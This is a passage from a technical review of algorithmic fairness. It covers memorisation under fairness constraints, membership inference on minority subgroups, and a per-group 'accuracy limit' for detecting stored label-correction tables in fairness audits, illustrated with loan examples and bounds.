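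Pepin and colleagues cite Chang and Shokri's work as showing that models memorise more under equal opportunity constraints. That is accurate for the definition Pepin and colleagues use, which covers both labels. The narrower definition, which requires only equal true positive rates, barely changed the attack's success rate (60.7% before and 60.5% after), since it places no requirement on people with a negative label. Standard post-processing did not cause memorisation either. It achieved equality by lowering the majority group's training accuracy on negative cases from 85.6% to 48.4%, and attacks on the smallest subgroup became less successful.

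Chang and Shokri then trained decision trees on real data about bank customers, criminal defendants (COMPAS) and law students. Each figure below is the larger of the two differences in error rates between groups, averaged over 20 runs.

| Data and attribute | Training disparity, before and after constraint | Test disparity, before and after constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Bank, age | 0.063, 0.001 | 0.074, 0.066 |
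| COMPAS, race | 0.097, 0.002 | 0.133, 0.067 |
| COMPAS, gender | 0.117, 0.001 | 0.107, 0.080 |
| Law school, race | 0.236, 0.002 | 0.165, 0.112 |
| Law school, gender | 0.035, 0.002 | 0.039, 0.033 |

The constraint nearly eliminated the disparity on the training data in every case. It also always reduced the disparity on the test data, but never by more than half. The law school results by race most closely resemble a correction table. For white students with a negative label, training accuracy rose from 43.4% to 54.3% while test accuracy rose only from 10.8% to 11.8%, and the attack's success rose from 71% to 82%. Most of the reduction in test disparity came from lower accuracy for non-white students with a negative label, which fell from 28.6% to 23.3%.

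How much a model memorises also depends on its capacity. With shallower trees, the constraint raised the attack's success on the same white students by only two percentage points.

### Does every fairness method cause memorisation?

Chang and Shokri tested mainly one fairness method. Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues (*Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs*, 2026) compared five, using five types of model, three membership inference attacks and ten variants of standard data sets, with 20 runs for each result. They did not find that fairness methods generally make people in the training data easier to identify. The method Chang and Shokri used protected those people poorly with single decision trees and neural networks, consistent with the earlier results. With random forests, which combine many trees, it reduced the attacks' success more than any other method did.

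The smallest subgroups were the most exposed under every method. Suleymanov and colleagues explain this with an approximation in which removing one person from the training data changes the model's score for that person by an amount inversely proportional to the size of their subgroup. Removing someone from a subgroup of 25 would then change their score 20 times as much as removing someone from a subgroup of 500. The derivation assumes, among other things, that the groups have clearly different features or that separate parts of the model process them.

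Part of the pattern may be an artefact, because two of the three attacks choose the threshold that works best on the people under test. This inflates the attacks' success most for small subgroups, as in Chang and Shokri's experiment. The third attack, which compares a model's confidence with that of other models trained with and without the person, produced the same ranking, so the artefact is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

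Suleymanov and colleagues also found that overall accuracy usually changed by no more than three percentage points, while accuracy for individual subgroups changed by as much as 33. An auditor who looked only at overall accuracy would miss most of these methods' effects.

Models can memorise small groups even without a fairness constraint. *FairDropout* (2025) reports a large gap between training and test accuracy for blond men in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which most blond people are women. To test whether the network had memorised them, the researchers switched off the neurons that mattered most to each prediction. Changing a prediction for a blond man required switching off fewer neurons than changing one for other people. Switching off those neurons also did less damage to training accuracy for the group the network handled worst. This would be expected if a few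 neurons were dedicated to particular photographs.

*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) identifies a small set of neurons involved in memorising minority examples and counters their effect with a special round of training. This consistently improved test accuracy for minority groups on CelebA and on the bird photographs that Veldanda and colleagues used, which suggests that memorisation is not just a harmless by-product of training.

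Veldanda and colleagues provide similar evidence for models trained with a fairness penalty. They argued that MinDiff fails in large networks because a perfect fit leaves it nothing to penalise, so preventing a perfect fit should make it work again. They tested this by stopping training early, penalising large weights, and "flooding", which reverses the direction of training whenever the loss falls below a set floor. All three made large networks fairer on the test data, and with effective settings the large networks became fairer than the small ones.

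### Overfitting and chance

A disparity can also be smaller on the training data than on the test data without memorisation, for example by chance. In the bank data, the rarest combination of age group and label has about 85 people in each test half. If accuracy for them were near 50%, even a perfectly fair classifier would show an average disparity of about 0.04, which is most of the 0.066 that Chang and Shokri measured. The law school result by race is more secure, because the remaining disparity of 0.112 is about three times its standard error in a single test half.

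Laakom and colleagues' fairness generalisation error largely avoids this problem because it compares the disparity on the training list with the disparity on fresh lists of the same length, and chance inflates both equally. For a classifier fixed before the training list was seen, the expected generalisation error would be zero, however short the list. The positive errors they measured therefore show that training had adapted the model to the list.

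A classifier can adapt to a list of people without storing the individuals on it. If a lender tunes two cut-offs until the disparity among 100 applicants disappears, the cut-offs are overfitted, because part of that disparity was due to chance, but they contain no record of any particular applicant.

Laakom and colleagues prove upper bounds on the error in terms of mutual information, which measures how much the trained model reveals about its training data. For statistical parity, their basic bound, applied to the whole list, is

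√( (n/2) × E[(1/(n_A + 2) + 1/(n_B + 2))²] × I ),

where n is the length of the list, n_A and n_B are the numbers from each group, E denotes an average over possible lists, and I is the information the model carries about the features and group memberships in the list. Labels do not appear because statistical parity ignores them.

For the 2,000 loan applicants, the bound is about 0.063 × √I. It guarantees an error below 0.05 only if the model reveals less than one bit about the whole list, roughly the answer to a single yes-or-no question. A table of several hundred account numbers reveals far more, so the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. The bound for equalised odds depends on the size of the smallest combination of group and label, here 400 people, and is about 2.5 times as large for the same amount of information. Laakom and colleagues also derive tighter bounds, which followed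 the measured error closely in their experiments.

*Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about statistical parity. A disparity measured on training data carries over to the population if the model depends only weakly on the sample and neither group is very small. It is not enough for the model to depend weakly on the group labels, because it could still overfit the features.

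The first bound is smallest when the two groups are equally large, so Laakom and colleagues tried drawing half of every training batch from each group. With 2,500 COMPAS records and gender as the attribute, this lowered the test disparity of one fairness method from 0.026 to 0.003 and of another from 0.098 to 0.008. A third barely improved, from 0.136 to 0.126. These figures cover only test disparity, so they do not establish that balancing reduced overfitting. Balanced batches may have made the fairness penalties more effective, which would lower disparity on the training data too.

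Small test sets can also exaggerate the harm a fairness method does. Cherepanova and colleagues trained their chest X-ray model with a penalty for violating equalised odds and compared its performance for men and women, averaged over five conditions. With the penalty, the difference was 0.002 on the training images and 0.087 on the test images. Without it, the difference on the test images was 0.047. They concluded that such penalties can make a model less fair. But on the much larger validation set, the difference was 0.007 both with and without the penalty. This suggests the penalty had no effect, as one would expect for a network that already fits its training images almost perfectly.

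For comparison, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses 10,000 fresh cases to establish each model's reference disparity in selection rates. If the two groups are equal in size, the standard error of this disparity is at most 0.01 with 10,000 cases, but can reach 0.065 with 234, the size of the chest X-ray test set.

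## The accuracy limit: definition and proof

An auditor without held-out data must judge a classifier on the list its developer used, where a correction table outperforms every real predictor. Under the accuracy limit, that performance counts as evidence against the table. The features contain limited information about who will repay, so a procedure that is more accurate than they allow must be using information from another source.

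Let Ỹ be the output of a procedure that someone proposes as fair, and Y* the output of the optimal classifier. Under the accuracy limit, the procedure counts as non-trivial only if, for every group g,

P(Ỹ = Y | G = g) ≤ P(Y* = Y | G = g).

The right-hand side is a fixed number for each group. In the loan example it is 0.90 for group A and 0.80 for group B, so a lender who respects the limit can equalise accuracy only at 0.80 or below.

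On the 2,000 listed applicants, the table with 300 entries has an accuracy of 1.00 in both groups and exceeds the limit in both. The table with 100 entries leaves group A's accuracy at 0.90, which is within the limit, but raises group B's to 0.90, above its limit of 0.80. The table with 83 entries, which equalises the true and false positive rates, raises group B's accuracy to 0.883, which also exceeds the limit. Because the base classifier in this example is already optimal, any table that corrects errors without adding new ones exceeds the limit.

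A single limit on overall accuracy would be easier to evade. The optimal classifier has an overall accuracy of 0.85. A lender could reverse 50 correct predictions in group A and store 50 corrections for group B, which would bring both groups to 0.85 and leave overall accuracy unchanged. A separate limit for each group rules this out because group B's accuracy would exceed its limit of 0.80.

### Why a label-blind classifier cannot exceed the limit

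Consider everyone in group g with features x. A share η of them repay. A label-blind classifier approves each of them with the same probability p, so its accuracy among these people is

pη + (1 − p)(1 − η).

This is a weighted average of η and 1 − η, with weights p and 1 − p. It cannot exceed the larger of the two numbers:

pη + (1 − p)(1 − η) ≤ max(η, 1 − η).

The optimal classifier reaches this maximum because it always predicts the more likely label. Averaging both sides over the features of everyone in group g gives the label-blind classifier's accuracy on the left and the optimal classifier's on the right, which proves the inequality.

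In group B, 40% of applicants have strong files and 60% have weak files. The maximum accuracy is 0.75 on strong files and 5/6 on weak ones, so the maximum for the whole group is the weighted average, 0.30 + 0.50 = 0.80. A lender who approved 90% of the strong files and 20% of the weak ones, choosing at random within each type, would be correct for 70% of each. The argument also works for three or more labels, because a weighted average of several label probabilities cannot exceed the largest.

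The proof assumes only that prediction and label are independent among people with the same features and group. It does not depend on the type of model, the training method, or any fairness constraint the classifier satisfies.

Much of the research on fair classification makes this assumption from the start. Pichler, Romanelli and Piantanida (2025), in *Happiness as a Measure of Fairness*, write it as a pair of Markov conditions, which state what each output may depend on. The base prediction depends on the label and group only through the features, and the post-processing is of the standard kind. *Fairness-aware Bayes optimal functional classification* (2025) deals with features that form a whole curve, and looks for the most accurate fair classifier among randomised functions of the curve and the group. Every classifier considered in either paper already meets the accuracy limit, so adding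 the limit as a constraint would exclude none of them.

In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*, Wang, He and colleagues study a more demanding limit, the best combinations of accuracy and group fairness that any model can achieve for a given population. The accuracy limit is cruder because it caps each group's accuracy regardless of the disparity between groups.

### What a breach shows

Without the independence assumption, the accuracy formula has one more term. Let c be the covariance between prediction and label among people with the same features and group, with both coded as 0 or 1. It is positive when the procedure approves repayers more often than defaulters who look identical to it. Accuracy among these people is then

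pη + (1 − p)(1 − η) + 2c.

The first two terms cannot exceed the optimal classifier's accuracy, so a procedure that exceeds a group's accuracy limit by d must have an average covariance of at least d/2 in that group. For example, among group B's strong files, the full table approves all 300 people who repaid and none of the 100 who defaulted. The covariance is 0.1875, and the extra term, which is twice the covariance, raises accuracy from 0.625 to 1.

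If a procedure's accuracy exceeds the limit in the population, the procedure must therefore have information about outcomes beyond the features and group in the definition. That information need not come from stored labels. For example, the lender who used rent records to reach 0.90 in group B exceeds the 0.80 limit for credit files alone. Suppose the rent records divide group B as follows.

| Credit file | Rent record | Applicants | Repay | Likelier label |
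|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Good | 320 | 280 | Repay |
| Strong | Poor | 80 | 20 | Default |
| Weak | Good | 80 | 70 | Repay |
| Weak | Poor | 520 | 30 | Default |

Predicting the more likely label is now correct for 280 + 60 + 70 + 490 = 900 people, so the limit rises to 0.90 and the lender's classifier meets it. The comparison is valid only if the optimal classifier has every feature that the procedure uses.

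An extra feature can never lower the limit, because a classifier can ignore it. It raises the limit whenever it changes which label is more likely for some people, as it does here for 160 applicants. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) shows that, for models whose scores match outcomes on average across the whole population, greater accuracy reduces the total of miscalibration and imbalance between groups, which is a reason to encourage such gains. Calculating the limit without the rent records would penalise the lender for collecting them. But if every feature counts, account numbers count too, and they would raise the limit on the list to 1, so someone has to decide which features are legitimate.

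The limit also permits some of what Pepin and colleagues call memorisation. A specialised model that classifies one subgroup perfectly by using legitimate features is label-blind, even if a contractor uses it to game a fairness measure.

An apparent breach can also come from a poor reference classifier. If the lender had started with a rule that approves everyone, its accuracy would have been 0.60 in group A and 0.40 in group B. A fairness method that raised both to 0.80 would have beaten that rule without breaking the limit. *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (2026) warns of a related error: when the groups' proportions in the training data differ from those in the population of interest, a fairness constraint can partly correct the difference and so appear to raise accuracy. The paper recommends checking whether the gain persists against a baseline already corrected for the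 difference. The equivalent precaution for the accuracy limit is to find the optimal classifier for the same population used to measure the procedure's accuracy.

### The limit on a finite list

An honest classifier cannot exceed the limit in the population, but it can do so by luck on a finite list. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, shows how rarely this happens. Suppose a classifier has accuracy a in a group, and an auditor tests it on n randomly chosen members who had no influence on it. Then

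P(observed accuracy ≥ a + t) ≤ exp(−2nt²).

With n = 1,000 and t = 0.05, the bound is exp(−5), or about 0.7%. An honest classifier's true accuracy is at most the limit, so the chance that its measured accuracy exceeds the limit by 0.05 or more is also at most about 0.7%. The bound is conservative because it holds for any value of a; when a is 0.80, the actual probability is about 3 in 100,000. The table with 100 entries exceeds group B's limit by 0.10, for which the bound is about two in a billion.

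An auditor can add a margin to the limit. With two groups of n people each and a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting an honest classifier, the inequality gives a margin of √(ln 40 / (2n)). That is 0.136 for groups of 100, 0.043 for groups of 1,000 and 0.014 for groups of 10,000. In the loan example, a lender could store 42 corrections for each group and stay within the margin. With 100 people in each group, even a table that raised group B's accuracy from 0.80 to 0.90 would pass.

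These calculations fail if the people on the list influenced the classifier. A trained model is label-blind towards new applicants, because their labels played no part in its training, but it need not be label-blind towards the people it learned from. In an artificial loan problem, Pichler and colleagues trained a random forest that was 97% accurate on its training data and 83.3% accurate on test data. Chance alone would rarely produce such a gap on lists of a thousand or more, yet the developer need not have intended to store anyone's label. (The features and group determine the label in that problem, so the limit is 1 and neither figure breaks it.)

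How much the influence matters depends on how many options the developer had. Suppose the base classifier was trained elsewhere and the lender uses the list only to choose a standard post-processing rule. Each group then has four non-random rules: keep the predictions, reverse them, approve everyone or reject everyone. A randomised rule's expected accuracy on the list is an average of those four rules' accuracies, so it can exceed the limit by 0.05 only if at least one of them does. For a group of 1,000, the probability that this happens is at most four times 0.67%, or 2.7%. Pichler and colleagues similarly argue that their method needs only modest amounts of data. With two labels and one fairness measure, it has to estimate only 16 averages.

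A lender who stores 100 corrections for group B, by contrast, has more than 10^139 sets of 100 people to choose from, and multiplying the bound by that number leaves no guarantee. Accuracy far above the limit on training data is therefore good evidence that a procedure adapted to people's labels, but either a deliberate table or an overfitted model could produce it.

### Other meanings of "trivial"

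Most fairness researchers who call a classifier trivial mean that it is not accurate enough. In *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints*, Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues (2021) call a classifier non-trivial if it is more accurate than every constant classifier, a definition they take from Cummings and colleagues (2019). A constant classifier ignores its input, and the best one gives everybody the more common label. In the loan example, half of all applicants repay, so a non-trivial classifier must have an accuracy above 0.50.

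Canetti, Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions*, set a weaker condition. A classifier is non-trivial on a group if it gives some members a positive prediction and others a negative one. This excludes degenerate cases, such as a lender that approves nobody, for which the share of approved applicants who repay is undefined. Their classifiers are also "memoryless", but only in the sense that earlier decisions do not affect later ones, so a stored list of answers can be memoryless too.

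The definitions classify the procedures in the loan example differently.

| Procedure | Overall accuracy | Beats every constant | Both outputs in each group | Within the accuracy limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone | 0.50 | No | No | Yes |
| Approve half at random | 0.50 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Base classifier | 0.85 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Post-processing for equal opportunity | 0.80 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
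| 100 stored corrections | 0.90 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 300 stored corrections | 1.00 | Yes | Yes | No |

The older definitions set a minimum accuracy, and the accuracy limit sets a maximum. Impossibility theorems already include both extremes. Miconi (2017), in *The impossibility of "fairness"*, shows that several fairness measures conflict when base rates differ, except for perfect predictors and those that always give the same answer. Cangiotti and Loi (2022), in *Group Fairness Is Not Derivable From Justice*, conclude that a criminal court can guarantee all innocent defendants the same chance of acquittal, whatever their morally irrelevant features, only if it never errs, decides partly by lottery, or convicts everybody or nobody. *Paradoxes in Fair Computer-Aided Decision Making* (2017) calls a population, rather than a classifier, "trivial" if the groups' base rates are nearly equal or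 the features separate the two classes almost perfectly.

### When every fair classifier is trivial

Pinzón and colleagues prove that the accuracy floor can conflict with equal opportunity. In some populations, no label-blind classifier with equal true positive rates is more accurate than the best constant classifier. Cummings and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion for differentially private training, in which adding or removing one person's record barely changes the trained model. Pinzón and colleagues show that the conflict can arise without a privacy requirement.

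One of their examples has two groups, 0 and 1, and a single feature with two values. Scaled to 800 people, it looks like this.

| Group | Feature | People | True label positive | Optimal prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 300 | 135 | Negative |
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 75 | Positive |
| 1 | 0 | 200 | 150 | Positive |
| 1 | 1 | 200 | 160 | Positive |

The optimal classifier labels 550 people correctly, an accuracy of 0.6875. Predicting "positive" for everyone is correct for 520 people, an accuracy of 0.65. But the optimal classifier violates equal opportunity, because its true positive rate is 75/210 (0.357) in group 0 and 1.0 in group 1.

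If a developer lowers group 1's rate to 0.357, the classifier can make at most about 413 correct predictions in total. Raising both groups' rates together from there loses up to 30 correct predictions in group 0 and gains up to 137 in group 1. Each step gains more than it loses, so accuracy is highest when both rates reach 1, which requires a positive prediction for everyone with a positive label. Since every combination of group and feature includes such people, a label-blind classifier has to predict "positive" for everyone.

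The general theorem is that populations with this property exist for any set of features with at least two possible values. The proof constructs one in which everybody in group 1 is more likely to be positive than negative, while group 0 contains some people who are more likely to be positive and some who are more likely to be negative. It then imposes two conditions. First, predicting positive for someone in group 1 must raise expected accuracy by at least as much as predicting positive for a likely negative in group 0 lowers it. Second, group 0 must need fewer extra positive predictions than group 1 for the same rise in the true positive rate. Together, these conditions mean that raising both groups' true positive rates to 1 increases expected accuracy.

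The theorem requires uncertain labels, since an optimal classifier that made no errors would satisfy equal opportunity. According to Pinzón and colleagues, the conflict also cannot arise when each group contains some people whose probability of a positive label is above 1/2 and some whose probability is below 1/2. Group 1 in their example fails this condition because it has nobody below 1/2, but the loan population meets it.

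A classifier can usually satisfy both a floor and a ceiling on accuracy, but in some populations none can. If repayment is more likely than default for every combination of features and group, approving everyone is already optimal. Pinzón and colleagues prove that no label-blind classifier can then be more accurate than a constant one, and any procedure that is more accurate must break the accuracy limit in at least one group.

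The theorem covers only predictors that are functions of features and group, so it does not apply to a correction table. In the example with 800 people, a developer could store corrections for the 135 people in group 0 whom the optimal classifier wrongly predicts to be negative. Both true positive rates would then be 1, and accuracy on the list would be 0.856, above the floor of 0.65. A minimum accuracy requirement alone would therefore accept the table in a population where no fair classifier without memorised corrections can pass. The accuracy limit excludes the table because group 0's accuracy would be 0.94, above the limit of 0.60.

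## Where the accuracy limit is empty, too strict or too weak

The accuracy limit excludes a correction table only if the outcome is uncertain given the features and group. In the loan example it is quite uncertain, since a quarter of group B's applicants with strong credit files default. If features and group determine the outcome exactly, the limit is 1 for every group, and no procedure can exceed it.

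### When the optimal accuracy is 1

Some image-recognition tasks come very close to this. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) quotes a test error of 0.05%, or five mistakes in 10,000, for a neural network that sorts photographs into animals and vehicles. The optimal classifier can hardly do worse, so the limit for such photographs is about 0.9995 or higher. Suppose two cameras took 5,000 photographs each, and a weaker classifier is right for 95% of the first camera's and 90% of the second's. Its developer could store corrections for 250 of the 500 errors on the second camera's photographs, report an accuracy of 0.95 for both cameras, and stay well below the limit.

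The limit can also be empty when outcomes are uncertain, if an auditor computes the optimum from a finite list. The most accurate rule for the list assigns each combination of features and group the label that is more common among the listed people with that combination. If no two people share a combination, this label is always the person's own. The optimal accuracy on the list is then 1, and the full correction table passes.

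Even without account numbers, a modest number of ordinary features can identify each applicant. If 30 yes-or-no features each split the applicants evenly and independently, there are about a billion possible combinations, and the chance that all 2,000 applicants have different combinations is 99.8%. Real features are less evenly spread, but a lender that records exact income and date of birth would get much the same result.

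Even when people share features, the list overstates the optimal accuracy unless many people share each combination of features. Suppose everyone in a population repays with probability 0.75, so the true optimal accuracy is 0.75.

| Listed people per combination of features | Expected optimal accuracy on the list |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.813 |
| 5 | 0.777 |
| 10 | 0.755 |

Ushio and colleagues analyse the same effect in a different setting, where several people label each case and the share of positive labels is used to estimate its true probability. They prove that the estimate of the optimal error is not too high on average. As labels accumulate, the shortfall shrinks quickly for clear cases but slowly for cases whose true probability is near 50%. With one label per case, the estimated error is always zero.

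The limit therefore has to come from the population, even when the accuracy that an auditor compares with it comes from a list.

### Which optimal classifier

The "most accurate rule" could also mean the single rule that is right most often overall without using group membership. That choice makes the limit far too strict for a small group whose outcomes differ from the majority's.

Suppose 80% of people are in group A and have a 0.9 chance of a positive label, and 20% are in group B and have a 0.3 chance. Everyone has the same features. A rule that ignores group cannot distinguish between people, so the most accurate such rule predicts "positive" for everybody.

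| Rule | Accuracy, group A | Accuracy, group B | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive for everyone | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| Negative for everyone | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| Coin toss | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Positive for A, negative for B | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.86 |

With the first rule as the reference, the limit for group B is 0.30. The other three rules all exceed it, although none of them uses anybody's stored label. Under this limit, a coin toss would count as memorisation, and so would almost any attempt to serve group B better than the rule that serves it worst.

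The proof that label-blind classifiers stay within the limit does not cover this version, because the proof needs a reference that picks the more likely label within each group. Taking the best rule for each group separately restores the guarantee. The limits become 0.90 for group A and 0.70 for group B, and all four rules in the table meet them.

In *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Liu and Molinari (2024) define these separate optima formally. They consider every pair of group error rates that some algorithm can achieve from a given set of features and, for each group, mark the pair in which that group's error is lowest. In the example, a group-blind algorithm is defined by the probability p of predicting "positive". Its error rate is 0.9 − 0.8p in group A and 0.3 + 0.4p in group B. Group A's error is lowest at p = 1 and group B's at p = 0, so no single p minimises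 both.

A reference classifier that uses group membership achieves both. An auditor can apply these limits even to a lender that cannot legally use group membership, because the best rule for either group alone does not need it.

For such a lender, however, the limits are loose. Suppose a classifier predicts "positive" for all 800 people in group A and all 200 in group B, making 140 errors in group B. A developer could store corrections for 80 of those errors and raise group B's accuracy from 0.30 to 0.70 without exceeding either limit, although no group-blind rule without stored corrections could reach both 0.90 in group A and 0.70 in group B.

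The choice of optimum matters only when the same features predict different labels in different groups. In the loan example, strong files predict repayment and weak files predict default in both groups, so every version of the optimum gives 0.90 and 0.80.

### Narrow models and old features

A reference classifier can also be too weak because its designer allowed only simple rules. Suppose that 300 members of a group have little debt, 400 have moderate debt and 300 have heavy debt. Their repayment rates are 20%, 90% and 20%, perhaps because many people with little debt have never managed a loan. The best rule with a single cut-off approves everyone above the lower boundary, or everyone below the upper one, and is right for 660 of the 1,000. A rule that approves only people with moderate debt is right for 840. An auditor who took the best single cut-off as optimal would set the limit at 0.66,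 and this rule would exceed it by 0.18 even though it can be stated in one line.

Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by maximising accuracy over all possible classifiers, so the maximum depends on the population and the features but not on the model type or training method. They treat the gap between a trained model's accuracy and this maximum as a shortcoming of the model. On that definition, a better model can close the gap but cannot exceed the maximum.

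New features are harder to handle because they change the limit. Rent records raised group B's limit from 0.80 to 0.90, but if they are missing for a random half of the group, the limit is 0.85. A lender that later obtains the rest can legitimately reach 0.90, which would look like cheating to an auditor still using the old limit. Wang and colleagues found that fairness methods can achieve much less when groups differ in which values are missing, so people with incomplete records may gain the most from such an update.

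Updating the limit requires data on the new feature, and the lender may be the only one who has any. A lender with a correction table could attribute its accuracy to a confidential data source. An auditor who could not examine that source could not calculate the right limit. It seems reasonable to put the burden of proof on the lender, but the definition of the limit does not require this.

### A table with random errors

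A lender can use stored labels and stay within the accuracy limit by deliberately making some of the labels wrong. Suppose it stores the true labels of all 2,000 applicants, then reverses the labels of a random 20% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Repayers approved | 480 of 600 | 320 of 400 |
| Defaulters approved | 80 of 400 | 120 of 600 |
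| True positive rate | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Accuracy limit | 0.90 | 0.80 |

The table satisfies equal accuracy and equalised odds and meets the accuracy limit in both groups. To pass an audit, the lender has given up some accuracy on the list, where the base classifier scored 0.85 overall, but it treats anyone new as it did before.

The table still uses the stored labels. Among group B's applicants with strong files, it approves 240 of the 300 repayers and 20 of the 100 defaulters, whereas a label-blind classifier would approve both at the same rate, apart from chance. Every label-blind classifier meets the accuracy limit in the population, but so do some procedures that copy labels, so the limit is a necessary but not sufficient condition for label-blindness.

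Additional limits would catch this particular table. Its accuracy on group B's strong files is 0.80, whereas the optimal classifier manages only 0.75 on them. The balanced error rate, which is the average of the false positive rate and the share of repayers rejected, also gives it away. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, derive the lowest balanced error rate that any classifier can achieve. If θ is the base rate, it is the average over the population of

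½ × min( η/θ, (1 − η)/(1 − θ) ).

For group B this comes to 0.208. The table's balanced error rate is 0.20, which is impossibly good.

The lender can respond by reversing 25% of the labels instead of 20%. Accuracy is then 0.75 in every group and for every type of file, and the balanced error rate is 0.25, so the table passes all of these checks. Among applicants with the same file, it still approves 75% of repayers and 25% of defaulters.

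Adding more limits of this kind cannot solve the problem. An honest lender could get the same true and false positive rates in both groups by randomising some decisions, without using any labels. A test based only on the eight counts must therefore accept both procedures or reject both. An auditor could instead compare the approval rates of repayers and defaulters with identical features, but this requires many people with each combination of features, and many real lists have only one.

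A developer with a mediocre classifier doesn't need random errors. If the base classifier were right for only 70% of group B, 100 stored corrections would raise that to 80%, exactly the limit.

### Estimating the optimal accuracy

The limits in the loan example are exact because we made up the population. For real data, somebody has to estimate them.

One approach estimates the optimal error from ordinary records of features and outcomes. Noshad, Xu and Hero (2019), in *Learning to Benchmark*, do this using the distribution of features within each class. Their guarantee requires these distributions to vary smoothly and stay between fixed positive bounds, so it doesn't cover a feature with only two values, such as a strong or weak credit file. Liu and Molinari estimate the lowest error for each group and provide large-sample methods for judging the uncertainty. Their methods also require smoothly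 distributed features, and relatively few people for whom approval and rejection are almost equally good. For features with a few distinct values, they suggest adding a little random noise.

The more recent approach uses soft labels, which are probabilities such as 0.75 instead of outcomes such as "repaid". Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, pointed out that the features are then unnecessary. Each person's soft label, cᵢ, takes the place of η, so the estimated limit for a group of n people is

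1 − (1/n) × Σ min(cᵢ, 1 − cᵢ).

If the soft labels are exact, the only uncertainty comes from which people are in the sample. Ishida and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate from a sample of n people is within √(ln(2/δ) / (8n)) of the true value. For 1,000 people and 95% confidence, this margin is 0.021.

In 2026, Sharma and colleagues extended the method to estimate the lowest error possible under a fairness constraint. They use one part of the data to estimate each group's cut-off and another to estimate the error and disparity at those cut-offs, and they repeat this until the disparity is as small as required. Their theorem requires about 215,000 people in the second part of the data alone to guarantee an error estimate within 0.02 at 95% confidence, compared with about 1,150 for the unconstrained optimum. Such guarantees are conservative, but the accuracy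 limit has the advantage of needing only the unconstrained optimum for each group.

The main difficulty is obtaining exact soft labels. Sharma and colleagues found none for the data sets that fairness researchers normally use, so they used CIFAR-10H, a set of photographs each labelled by about 50 people. They treated one way of dividing the photographs as the label and another as the group. For Adult, a standard data set for testing fairness methods, they trained a logistic regression on the recorded outcomes and used its predicted probabilities. This brings back the problem of the narrow model class, because the estimated optimum can be only as good as the logistic regression's model of the population.

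### False alarms and misses

If an auditor estimates the accuracy limit too low, classifiers without stored corrections can fail the audit, and if the estimate is too high, classifiers with them can pass. The base classifier's accuracy on group B is 0.80, so it fails if the auditor sets the group's limit at 0.75. If the auditor sets it at 0.85, a lender can store corrections for 50 of the group's 1,000 applicants and still pass.

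To avoid false alarms, an auditor has to allow for chance in both the procedure's measured accuracy and the estimated limit. Suppose the soft labels are exact, the two groups are equal in size, and the auditor accepts a 5% total risk of wrongly rejecting an honest classifier. Splitting that risk equally among the four estimates gives the following margins.

| People per group | Margin for measured accuracy | Margin for the limit | Total | Corrections per group that fit within it |
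|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.148 | 0.074 | 0.222 | 22 |
| 1,000 | 0.047 | 0.023 | 0.070 | 70 |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 0.007 | 0.022 | 222 |

The last column assumes an optimal base classifier, as in the loan example. As the sample grows, the number of hidden corrections rises, but they make up a smaller share of the group. A group much smaller than the other needs a wider margin, so stored corrections are easiest to hide in the smaller group, where the fairness constraint may matter most.

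Errors in the soft labels can do more damage, because a larger sample does not remove them. Overconfident soft labels, which are too close to 0 or 1, cause misses. Ishida and colleagues saw this overconfidence when they used probabilities from neural networks trained on ordinary labels, and their estimates of the optimal error tended to be too low. Averaging only a few votes per picture also lowers the estimate. With about 50 votes per picture the effect is small, and Ushio and colleagues bound it at 0.003 for the animal and vehicle photographs.

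Votes are a poor substitute for probabilities in lending, however many people vote. An applicant repays or defaults only once, so nobody can collect 50 outcomes for the same person. Fifty loan officers might all expect an applicant with a strong file to repay, which gives a soft label of 1, even though only 75% of such applicants in group B repay. If the officers also all agreed about each weak file, the estimated limit would be 1, and every correction table would pass.

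Soft labels that are too cautious cause false alarms instead, and calibration does not always prevent this. In an example from Ushio and colleagues, two classes are equally common and perfectly distinguishable, so the optimal error is 0. A soft label of 0.5 for everyone is perfectly calibrated, yet it gives an estimated error of 0.5. Similarly, if the lender gave each applicant their group's base rate as a soft label, both limits would be 0.60, and the base classifier would exceed them by 0.30 and 0.20. With enough data, soft labels that are calibrated within each group can make the estimated error too high but not too low, because replacing different probabilities with their average never lowers it.

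Ushio and colleagues' remedy needs only soft labels that rank cases correctly. It sorts the cases by soft label, then uses isotonic regression to find the never-decreasing sequence of probabilities that best fits the recorded outcomes. These probabilities go into the formula for the optimal error. A lender could do this within each group using its own credit scores and one outcome per applicant. The estimate becomes accurate as the sample grows if people with higher scores really are more likely to repay. But the guaranteed limit on its error shrinks slowly, roughly with the cube root of the sample size, so halving it takes about eight times as many people. A score that leaves out something important, such as rent records, will rank some applicants wrongly, so the guarantee no longer applies.

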